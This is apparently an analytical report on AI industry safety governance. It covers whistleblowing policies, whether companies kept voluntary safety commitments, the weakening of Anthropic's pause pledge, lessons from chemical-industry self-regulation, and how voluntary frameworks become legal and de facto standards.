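The last step is to publish the policy and tell staff about it. AIWI found in interviews that many people at frontier companies didn't know about or understand their employers' channels. One respondent to its survey said that even asking felt uncomfortable. At a small company, asking about the policy could make someone a suspect, so the full text should be on the public website, where staff can read it without asking anyone.

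### Evidence on internal channels

In the largest study of internal channels, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed NAVEX data on nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They measured how actively each company's staff used its system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with later lawsuits and settlements.

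*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which used data from more than 900 companies. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth.

| | Following year | Following three years |
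|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

More internal reports were not associated with more reports to regulators either. This is some evidence against the fear that a channel will create trouble. Stubben and Welch attribute their findings to managers using internal reports to deal with problems before they become lawsuits.

But the study doesn't prove that the channels caused the difference. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, and poor governance could lead to more lawsuits by itself. All the companies also had a reporting system, so the study compared heavier use with lighter use and didn't test the effect of having a channel at all.

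The results are even harder to apply to a company of 60. If one employee in 100 made a report each year, the example company would receive one about every 20 months, too few to tell whether employees had little to report or didn't trust the channel. A 4% reduction in lawsuits also means little to a company that might face one every few years. Most of the reports in the study concerned issues such as harassment, theft and accounting at much larger employers. The study offers no direct evidence that a channel would reveal a skipped biology test.

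AIWI cites SEC figures showing that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients in 2021 had first tried to report internally. It also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. That is a share of retaliation cases, not the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation. It is high partly because most people start inside the company, and because an employer can't easily punish someone for an SEC report it doesn't know about. Still, it is a good reason not to make staff use the internal channel before they go to a regulator.

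A small company can learn more from a yearly anonymous survey than from counting reports. The company could ask staff whether they know who receives reports, whether they would use the channel if the founder were involved, and whether they have ever kept a safety concern to themselves. The outside lawyer should collect the answers and report only totals, since even a job title could identify someone among 60 people. The lawyer can also test the channel by sending a fictional report and checking that it reaches the board member without passing through the founder.

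### Which AI companies have published their policies

Two of the six major developers that AIWI tracked had published a whistleblowing policy by December 2025. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its severance terms. Anthropic published one in December 2025, which AIWI calls partial because it covers only breaches of Anthropic's safety framework. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published only fragments or nothing. The Information reported that OpenAI updated its policy in 2026, and that one unnamed company had responded to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

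AIWI argues in *AI Companies*, its page for that campaign, that these policies contain no trade secrets, so publishing one should not hurt a company competitively. It also wants companies to publish results, such as the number of reports, how they were resolved and how many reporters later left. None of the six companies did so when AIWI rated them. The example company should publish its policy but be careful with yearly figures, because the founder's circle could work out from "one report, upheld" who had made the report. It could instead publish three-year totals and give the full details only to the board member and the outside lawyer.

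## Checking whether voluntary promises are kept

Customers can learn what a company has promised by reading its safety framework or whistleblower policy. Checking whether the company kept those promises is harder because it holds most of the evidence. The most detailed attempt so far covered promises that 16 AI companies made to the White House.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises. These included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who found flaws, and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

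Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

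The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which they have to do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they regularly shared non-public safety information with the government.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero. These figures count Palantir as zero, but elsewhere in the paper Wang and colleagues give it full marks because it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero.

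The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership earned two of the 30 points, because the researchers counted the forum as a way to share information about risks, but that accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

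Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores. The scores also don't show whether signing changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway.

### Why the startups scored low

The table compares OpenAI with the four startups among the companies outside the forum. The last column leaves out the four indicators on watermarking (marking audio and images as AI-generated), for reasons explained below.

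| Company | Overall | Public reporting | Red-teaming | Weight security | Overall without watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 71% | 100% | 67% | 81% |
| Cohere | 43% | 71% | 33% | 0% | 35% |
| Inflection | 37% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 57% | 33% | 0% | 31% |
| Scale AI | 37% | 43% | 33% | 0% | 27% |

Company size explains little of the gap. The four startups averaged 38% or 39%, and the six larger companies outside the forum averaged 40% to 42%. The averages are uncertain because the paper has conflicting figures for Scale AI and Palantir. Without Apple, the larger companies would average about 46%. Anthropic, also a startup and far smaller than Apple or IBM, scored 80%.

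The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The July group's high average comes entirely from its six forum members. Inflection, the seventh company, signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored no better than the startups that signed two months later. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which may better explain its low score. Signing late may have hurt Apple more, since it had only five months before the evidence cutoff.

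Some commitments didn't fit the companies that signed them, which both raised and lowered the startups' scores. Cohere, Inflection and Scale AI automatically received all four watermarking points because their main models didn't produce audio or images. Without the watermarking indicators, the gap between Cohere and OpenAI grows from 40 to 46 percentage points.

The commitment on weight security suited some companies less well. Stability AI publishes its weights, so it only has to protect them until release. Scale AI mainly supplies data and tests to other developers. It would have scored 47% if the researchers had given it the same automatic credit as Palantir. It also received no points for red-teaming OpenAI's GPT-4, because the researchers scored only each company's work on its own models.

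Another problem was that the July commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. On a literal reading, Inflection had promised nothing about a model no better than GPT-4. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so even small developers had commitments to keep.

Part of the gap probably exists because companies did safety work but didn't publish it. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Cohere missed 17 points, and for ten of them the researchers found related activity but judged it insufficient or irrelevant. For example, Cohere cited SOC 2, limited staff access to its cloud systems and ran an invitation-only programme that paid outsiders to find flaws. If it had published enough detail to earn the three points for these measures, its score would have risen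 to 53%, the average for all 16 companies.

Publishing more would not have closed the rest of the gap. In six of the 17 cases, the researchers found no sign that Cohere had done anything, including internal red-teaming. The forum members were the companies building the most advanced models, and they had more safety staff and faced more public scrutiny, but the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

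The startups did best where the work cost little or helped sell the product. Cohere matched OpenAI on public reporting, largely through a good model card. Only Inflection and Google earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. Inflection earned it by authorising its team to block malicious users, which requires a management decision more than money.

The scores can also be too generous. Cohere, Stability AI and Scale AI each earned their only red-teaming point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in August 2023. But the researchers scored Cohere on Command R+ and Stability AI on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which both came out in 2024, so the event can't have tested either model.

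### The record by 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers nine companies, but none of the four startups. A panel of seven experts graded each company on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute also sent the companies a survey about practices that outsiders can't see.

| Company | Grade | Answered the survey | Has published a full safety framework |
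|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | No | No |

The five companies that answered the survey received the five highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may itself raise the grade, since survey participation is one of the indicators. xAI's failing grade shows that a framework can have little value, since the reviewers found no procedure connecting the thresholds in xAI's framework to decisions about releasing a model.

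The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and its priorities affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. This indicator measures agreement with a position more than it measures a safety practice. The grades also predate the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect it.

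Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had also failed to publish the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories (40%), including all three Chinese companies on its list, had not published one about 18 months after the summit. This promise is unusually easy to check because it requires a public document. Outsiders should therefore expect lower compliance with promises about what happens inside a company, which are harder to check.

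*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assessed several systems of AI governance on six dimensions. It rated frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing on four and strained on the other two, partly because companies can revise them unilaterally. The American regime for AI in medical devices, where the regulator can keep a product off the market, had no failing ratings.

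### How Anthropic's pledge to pause weakened

A company can also change a promise before having to keep it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that general pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

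Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it will delay until its own protections are as good. Outsiders can hardly check whether either situation holds, because both depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to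 tell.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might not be able to achieve the strongest security in the old policy.

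Critics object that the new policy leaves too much to Anthropic's judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He says it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers wrote of a "moving goalpost".

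*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. This is a good defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also supports the critics' practical point, because a pledge that a company may withdraw gives outsiders little protection when keeping it becomes burdensome.

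The old policy affected Anthropic's behaviour while the cost of following it was manageable. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons, at what it says was a reasonable cost. It dropped the pledge before reaching levels it might not have been able to afford. It also announced and explained the change, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy.

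Version 3.0 is stronger on disclosure. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Outside experts must also review any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. None of Anthropic's models met those conditions in February 2026, but the company was already running trial reviews.

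A company below the thresholds can't easily use Anthropic's main argument. The example company isn't at the frontier, so delaying a release wouldn't put a less careful developer there. The company may lose sales, which can be a legitimate reason to revise a promise, but it should say that this is the reason.

### What audits and sanctions did in other industries

The chemical industry has a longer record of promises like these. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The next year, the Canadian chemical producers' association launched Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution and safety. The main American chemical trade association adopted it a few years later and required all its members to join. In its early years the American programme had no outside audits, and the association didn't visibly punish members that fell short.

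In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using a federal inventory in which factories must report their toxic releases. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, then compared members and non-members against that estimate.

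King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work.

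Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) reached a more encouraging result in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, a study of the international environmental management standard ISO 14001. An outside auditor must check a facility before it can be certified, but the facility pays the auditor and doesn't have to publish the findings. Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified facilities among more than 3,000 that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major pollution sources.

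Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions, legal compliance, and the possibility that facilities already likely to improve were the ones that sought certification. The statistical methods for addressing that possibility rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test, so the result is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

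Outside audits are a plausible explanation for the different results, but the programmes also differed in other ways. Responsible Care included reluctant companies because the association required its members to join, whereas ISO 14001 attracted facilities that wanted a certificate. Customers such as Ford and General Motors also told their suppliers to get certified, so a supplier that failed an audit could lose business. Together the studies suggest that a signature alone is poor evidence that a company is keeping its promise, and that even a fairly weak audit can help when someone cares about the result.

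AI researchers can't yet run the same kind of study. King and Lenox could compare promises with pollution because the law required every large factory to report its releases, whether or not it had joined the programme. No similar inventory exists for AI incidents or dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues could therefore measure what companies disclosed, but not whether their models became safer.

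### A checklist for judging a small company's claims

Unlike those researchers, a customer or investor can ask the company for evidence that isn't public. It should ask in writing, because a company that gives a customer a false answer may be liable for deception.

| Check | What to ask for | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated evidence | A test report with the date, model version and settings | The company tested this model before releasing it | Whether the company left out worse results |
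| Change log | Every version of the policy, with the changes marked | When a promise became weaker | Whether practice slipped before the text changed |
| Named owner | A person or role, and that person's power to delay a release | Who is responsible | Whether the chief executive will accept the decision |
| Tested trigger | A real case or a drill in which a high score stopped a release | The procedure has worked once | Whether it will work when a delay costs much more |
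| Third-party assessment | The full report, its scope and who paid for it | An outsider examined the evidence | Anything outside the scope |

The 2023 red-teaming event shows why the date and model version matter. A test report should name the exact model that customers can use, because fine-tuning after the test can change the result. An open-weight developer can include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if the file changes. Customers can then confirm that the published model is the one that was tested. The hash doesn't show when the test took place, so the company should also publish the report on or before release day.

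**Change log.** Anthropic lists its past policies online and provides marked-up comparisons for most of them, but not for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more revisions between April 2 and July 8, 2026. Frequent changes aren't a bad sign by themselves, but comparing their dates with the company's releases can show whether a limit rose just before a launch, which would deserve an explanation. A company that has just published its first policy won't have any changes to log. If a small company with an older policy keeps no log, the Internet Archive may have earlier copies.

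Naming someone as the owner of a safety promise achieves little unless that person has authority. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and Google DeepMind because it was unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At a company of 60 people, the customer should ask to speak to the owner for 20 minutes. Someone who does the job can explain the last test result and what the company did about it.

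Many small companies will never have had a model cross a threshold that triggers their safety commitments. They can instead run a drill by entering a fictional score above the limit into the release process and seeing whether anyone stops the launch. A real case is stronger evidence, especially if the delay cost money, but even that may not predict the company's next decision. Anthropic met its safeguard requirements when they were manageable, then changed the policy before they became much harder to meet.

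**Third-party assessment.** The scope of an outside review matters most. Anthropic's yearly review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good, so a company could pass such a review with a dangerous model. Anthropic's conditions for the experts who review its risk reports are a useful test of independence. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They may publish what they like, except confidential information. A small company may be unable to find or afford reviewers who meet all these conditions, but it can at least disclose which ones its reviewer doesn't meet.

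Suppose a bank is considering the example company's model and reads that the company tests every release for cyberattack ability. The company provides a report dated March 3, a week before the release, with a score of 18% on 100 tasks and a hash that matches the published weights. Its head of security is responsible for the decision to launch and can delay it. None of its models has crossed the 20% limit, and the company has never run a drill or hired an outside assessor.

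The bank can reasonably conclude that the test took place, but not that the company would have stopped the release if the score had been 26%. Because the weights and the test are public, the bank can pay a specialist to repeat the test. If the specialist's score is 24%, the bank shouldn't accuse the company of lying, since a six-point gap could easily arise by chance on 100 tasks. On 1,000 tasks, a gap that large almost certainly wouldn't arise by chance, so the bank should ask whether the two tests used the same settings. Before signing, the bank could also ask the company to run a drill and send the dated record, which would take a few hours of staff time.

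## How a voluntary practice becomes an industry standard

A drill becomes a de facto standard when most large customers ask their suppliers to run it, and not just one bank as part of one deal, because suppliers then have to run it even where no law applies to them. Of the three practices, the safety framework has come closest to becoming a de facto standard. It went from a non-profit's proposal to a California statute in about two years, but most of the companies that adopted it in that time were large.

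### From a proposal to a legal duty

METR proposed frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and in August 2024 METR compared the three companies' policies. All three set capability thresholds and conditions for halting development or release. No law required these policies, so the companies most likely copied their close competitors as governments began paying attention to AI safety.

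Governments then asked for a public promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to assess their models for potential harms, set thresholds at which those harms would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough (Hemmadi, 2024, *AI safety institutes form network*). Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Cohere's framework and xAI's draft both date from that month, and by March METR had twelve policies to compare.

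METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025. The deadline seems to have mattered more than the promise. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty, and none had done what they promised by the end of the year.

The European Union gave companies a legal reason to have a framework. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the Code of Practice of July 10, 2025, describes how to do it, starting with a safety and security framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports that the Commission had announced stricter checks for companies that don't sign. Meta still refused to sign, eight days after the Code came out.

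California went further that September by legally requiring large developers to have a safety framework and fining those that break their own. Most of these companies already had one, so legislators could copy an existing practice. Illinois then required large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Ten of the twelve frameworks that METR compared already included some intention to set up oversight, but left each company to decide who would check its work and when.

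### What the industry agrees on

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to explain how their frameworks use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't list those practices, so the largest developers in effect help create the consensus through their own conduct and then tell the public how they follow it. METR's comparison from March 2025 shows how much these developers agreed six months before the act became law.

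| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

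All nine elements have consensus in the sense that a majority of companies have adopted each one, but the only element every company has adopted is a plan for updating the document. Companies agree most about measures they might want for commercial reasons anyway, such as protecting their model weights from theft, and less about conditions that could stop a product.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42 contain all nine elements. Magic's has seven, NAVER's 2024 version has five and Cohere's has three. xAI and Nvidia left out both kinds of halting condition, so a small company that does the same can point to much larger ones. That is a reasonable answer to a customer who asks whether the company follows industry practice, but it doesn't show whether the practice is good enough.

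Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes the act's reliance on existing standards because it spares developers a separate set of rules for California. It also warns that reporting could become a formality. Large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, even if nothing has changed. A smaller company that copies the practice could drop the quarterly schedule and write a new summary only when it has trained a new model or learned something about an old one.

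### How a practice reaches smaller companies

Practices spread most easily by imitation, and a few smaller developers have already adopted some this way. METR publishes templates and offers to help companies write a policy, and the Frontier Model Forum has published a brief on what frameworks contain. A company can therefore produce a respectable document in a few weeks, but copying the tests and staff that support a framework is much harder.

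Statutes affect companies below the thresholds only indirectly, by giving them definitions and forms to copy. In the EU, officials also clarify the wording after publication. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes a taskforce in which the Code's signatories meet the Commission's AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, the office explained that developers can use data on how people use a model after release in their risk assessments. It also said that developers may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a developer relax its safeguards because other companies' models already pose the same risk. A smaller developer that wants to make this argument in its own framework can now compare it with the office's published view.

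Standards bodies work more slowly. Committees of experts draft a text, national members vote on it, and auditors can then certify companies against the result. ISO/IEC 42001 has reached startups this way, though it covers AI management in general and sets no capability thresholds. In the EU, developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until European standards come into effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Sending an employee to a standards committee for one day a month would take 96 hours a year and cost the example company about $12,000, which is affordable but hard to justify when no customer has asked for it.

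Large buyers can act faster because they don't need anyone's agreement. A hospital that must satisfy its own regulator might require its software supplier to use only models with a dated test report. The supplier then puts the same clause in its contract with the example company, which has never dealt with the hospital. Buyers' requirements have already led smaller AI companies to get general certificates, but there is little sign so far that buyers ask for a framework on severe risks.

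Insurers can make a practice a condition of cover or charge companies more if they don't follow it. They have started to do this for everyday failures of AI agents, as ElevenLabs' policy shows, but not for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. Insurers also need a standard that their underwriters can check quickly, so they probably depend on auditors or standards bodies to develop one first.

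Courts are usually the last to make a voluntary practice a standard, because they can rule only after someone is injured and sues. The Cato Institute points out that turning industry custom into a legal expectation could take time. A ruling could affect every developer at once, including those that never signed a voluntary commitment. For smaller AI companies, such a ruling is still only a possibility.

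### Who has joined the voluntary schemes

Since 2024, five national or international schemes have asked developers for safety promises. In the table, "smaller companies" means startups other than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including some that have raised a lot of money.

| Scheme | Companies | Smaller companies among them | Open to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20, including four that joined later | 01.AI, Cohere, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI | Four joined after the summit |
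| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | 21 in September 2026, plus xAI for the safety chapter only | Many, including Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral and Pleias | Yes, to providers of general-purpose models |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | None | Still the same six in December |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 10 | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Yes |
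| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | At least six took part | None of those six | Reports mention no procedure for joining |

Six signatories of the Seoul commitments had published no framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Another count found eight missing frameworks, probably because it included these two companies.

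Only two of the seven smaller startups that made the promise, Magic and Cohere, had kept it, compared with ten of the other 13 signatories. Cost may explain part of the difference, but it is a poor excuse for Mistral, which investors valued at more than €11 billion in 2025. Signing had also brought these companies immediate publicity, while writing a framework came later and missing the deadline had no visible consequence.

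Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories to the EU Code on August 1, 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, plus xAI. Some companies had joined and others were no longer listed, including Accexible, which had been on the Commission's list in April 2026. The Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, so the list may be slightly out of date.

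The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, but the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company whose models are all below 10^25 FLOP can therefore sign the whole Code without taking on any safety duty, unless the Commission designates one of its models as having systemic risk. Pleias, a French startup that specialises in small language models, is very likely in this position. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't give training compute or show whether any company below the threshold has chosen to follow the safety chapter anyway, so a customer would have to ask the company.

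President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House accord on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

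The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses these dates.

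No smaller company has signed the 2026 accord. More than two months after the accord, the administration was still meeting with the original six companies. The Biden administration's 2023 commitments added companies faster. Tech Monitor's *Adobe and IBM among latest to sign AI watermarking code* reports that eight more, including Cohere, Stability AI and Scale AI, joined about two months after the first group.

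Ten companies signed the Paris call declaration on November 9, 2026, along with several governments and four non-profits. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists all ten companies, which are the seven in the table plus Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to BetaKit, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

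The call touches on all three practices. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to shut the models down. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, collect them in a public repository and strengthen reporting of serious incidents. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The repository could be especially useful to smaller developers, who could compare their models with others that have been through the same tests.

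Seven of the ten companies that signed the call are smaller ones, which shows that startups will join a scheme open to them. Their reasons may have little to do with customers. Canada's government also signed, and had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

King Charles III launched the ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on December 4, 2026. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that developers and the companies that deploy their models should share proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. Others are that AI should be honest and transparent by design, and that people should make any decision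 to kill, convict or imprison someone.

The principles are much less demanding than the other schemes. They have no reporting requirement or enforcement, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes the organisers as saying they don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Reports disagree about whether anyone signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, refers to signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says the companies helped to draft the text and none formally signed it. The drafting took place in confidential discussions. A smaller company can still announce on its website that it has adopted the principles, but a customer would learn very little from that.

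### The objection that large companies raise their rivals' costs

Large developers helped write most of these documents. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more, because some of them will raise prices or leave the market. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Suppose a market has one company with revenue of $500 million and ten with $20 million each. A new standard costs the large company $2 million a year and each small one $600,000. One small company leaves the market, and the large one takes over a quarter of its sales, or $5 million. If half of that is profit, the large company gains $2.5 million and comes out $500,000 ahead, even though the standard costs it more than three times as much as it costs each rival.

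The White House accord shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Its layers of control suit a company with a compliance department and a large board. The example company, which has $20 million in revenue, would need at least one person to run the controls and another to check them, at $250,000 a year each. If it also paid an auditor $100,000 and two independent directors $50,000 each, the total would be $700,000 a year, or 3.5% of its revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same share would be $17.5 million.

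A de facto standard has no exemption for small companies, so the legal thresholds don't protect them from it. Buyers send their questionnaires to every supplier, and a buyer that has read about the accord may ask a company of 60 people for its board committee's minutes.

The best reply to the objection is that the large companies' standards are rather undemanding. If they wanted to burden their competitors, they would have filled their frameworks with precise and expensive tests. The median framework scored 18% in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, and Anthropic and others later weakened their pledges to pause. Meta could easily have afforded to comply with the EU Code but refused to sign it. The evidence so far suggests that these companies are more likely trying to limit their own obligations than to raise everyone's. Undemanding standards are less of a threat to small developers, but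 they also give the public less protection.

The objection is strongest when it concerns who takes part. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the Cato Institute warns that smaller companies will have no say in rules that may eventually govern them. The EU's process was more open. Academics, independent experts, civil society groups and companies that build on other developers' models contributed to the Code. A small developer that signs the Code can also seek a place in the taskforce alongside Google and OpenAI, even if the safety chapter doesn't yet apply to it. It would have to follow the chapters on transparency and copyright, but the AI Act imposes similar duties on it anyway.

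### The objection that voluntary schemes delay the law

After announcing a voluntary agreement, a government can say that the problem is under control. When President Trump signed the accord, he called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal duties, and its text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

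Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar complaint about the Paris call. He told Global News that he had nothing against its content, but that such statements can't replace regulation. He said the approach won't work without regulators to follow up, because it hasn't worked before. The Seoul record supports him on compliance. By June 2026, Mistral still had no full safety framework, two years after promising one. Five months later, its chief executive took part in the Paris meeting and the company signed new promises.

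The history of the safety framework suggests that voluntary adoption does not necessarily delay legislation. California enacted SB 53 two years after the first voluntary framework, and New York and Illinois followed. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a text to copy and evidence that companies could work under it. Legislative efforts also continued after the accord. Within ten weeks, California state agencies had recommended stricter incident reporting, and LaCasse reports that members of Congress were preparing for new debates on AI safety and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates had already put forward proposals.

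Companies also seem to sign voluntary codes more readily when a law will soon require them to comply anyway. CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, days before the legal duties began. However, many more organisations could sign this code than could join the other list, which has 21 signatories, because it is open to those that use generative AI as well as those that develop it.

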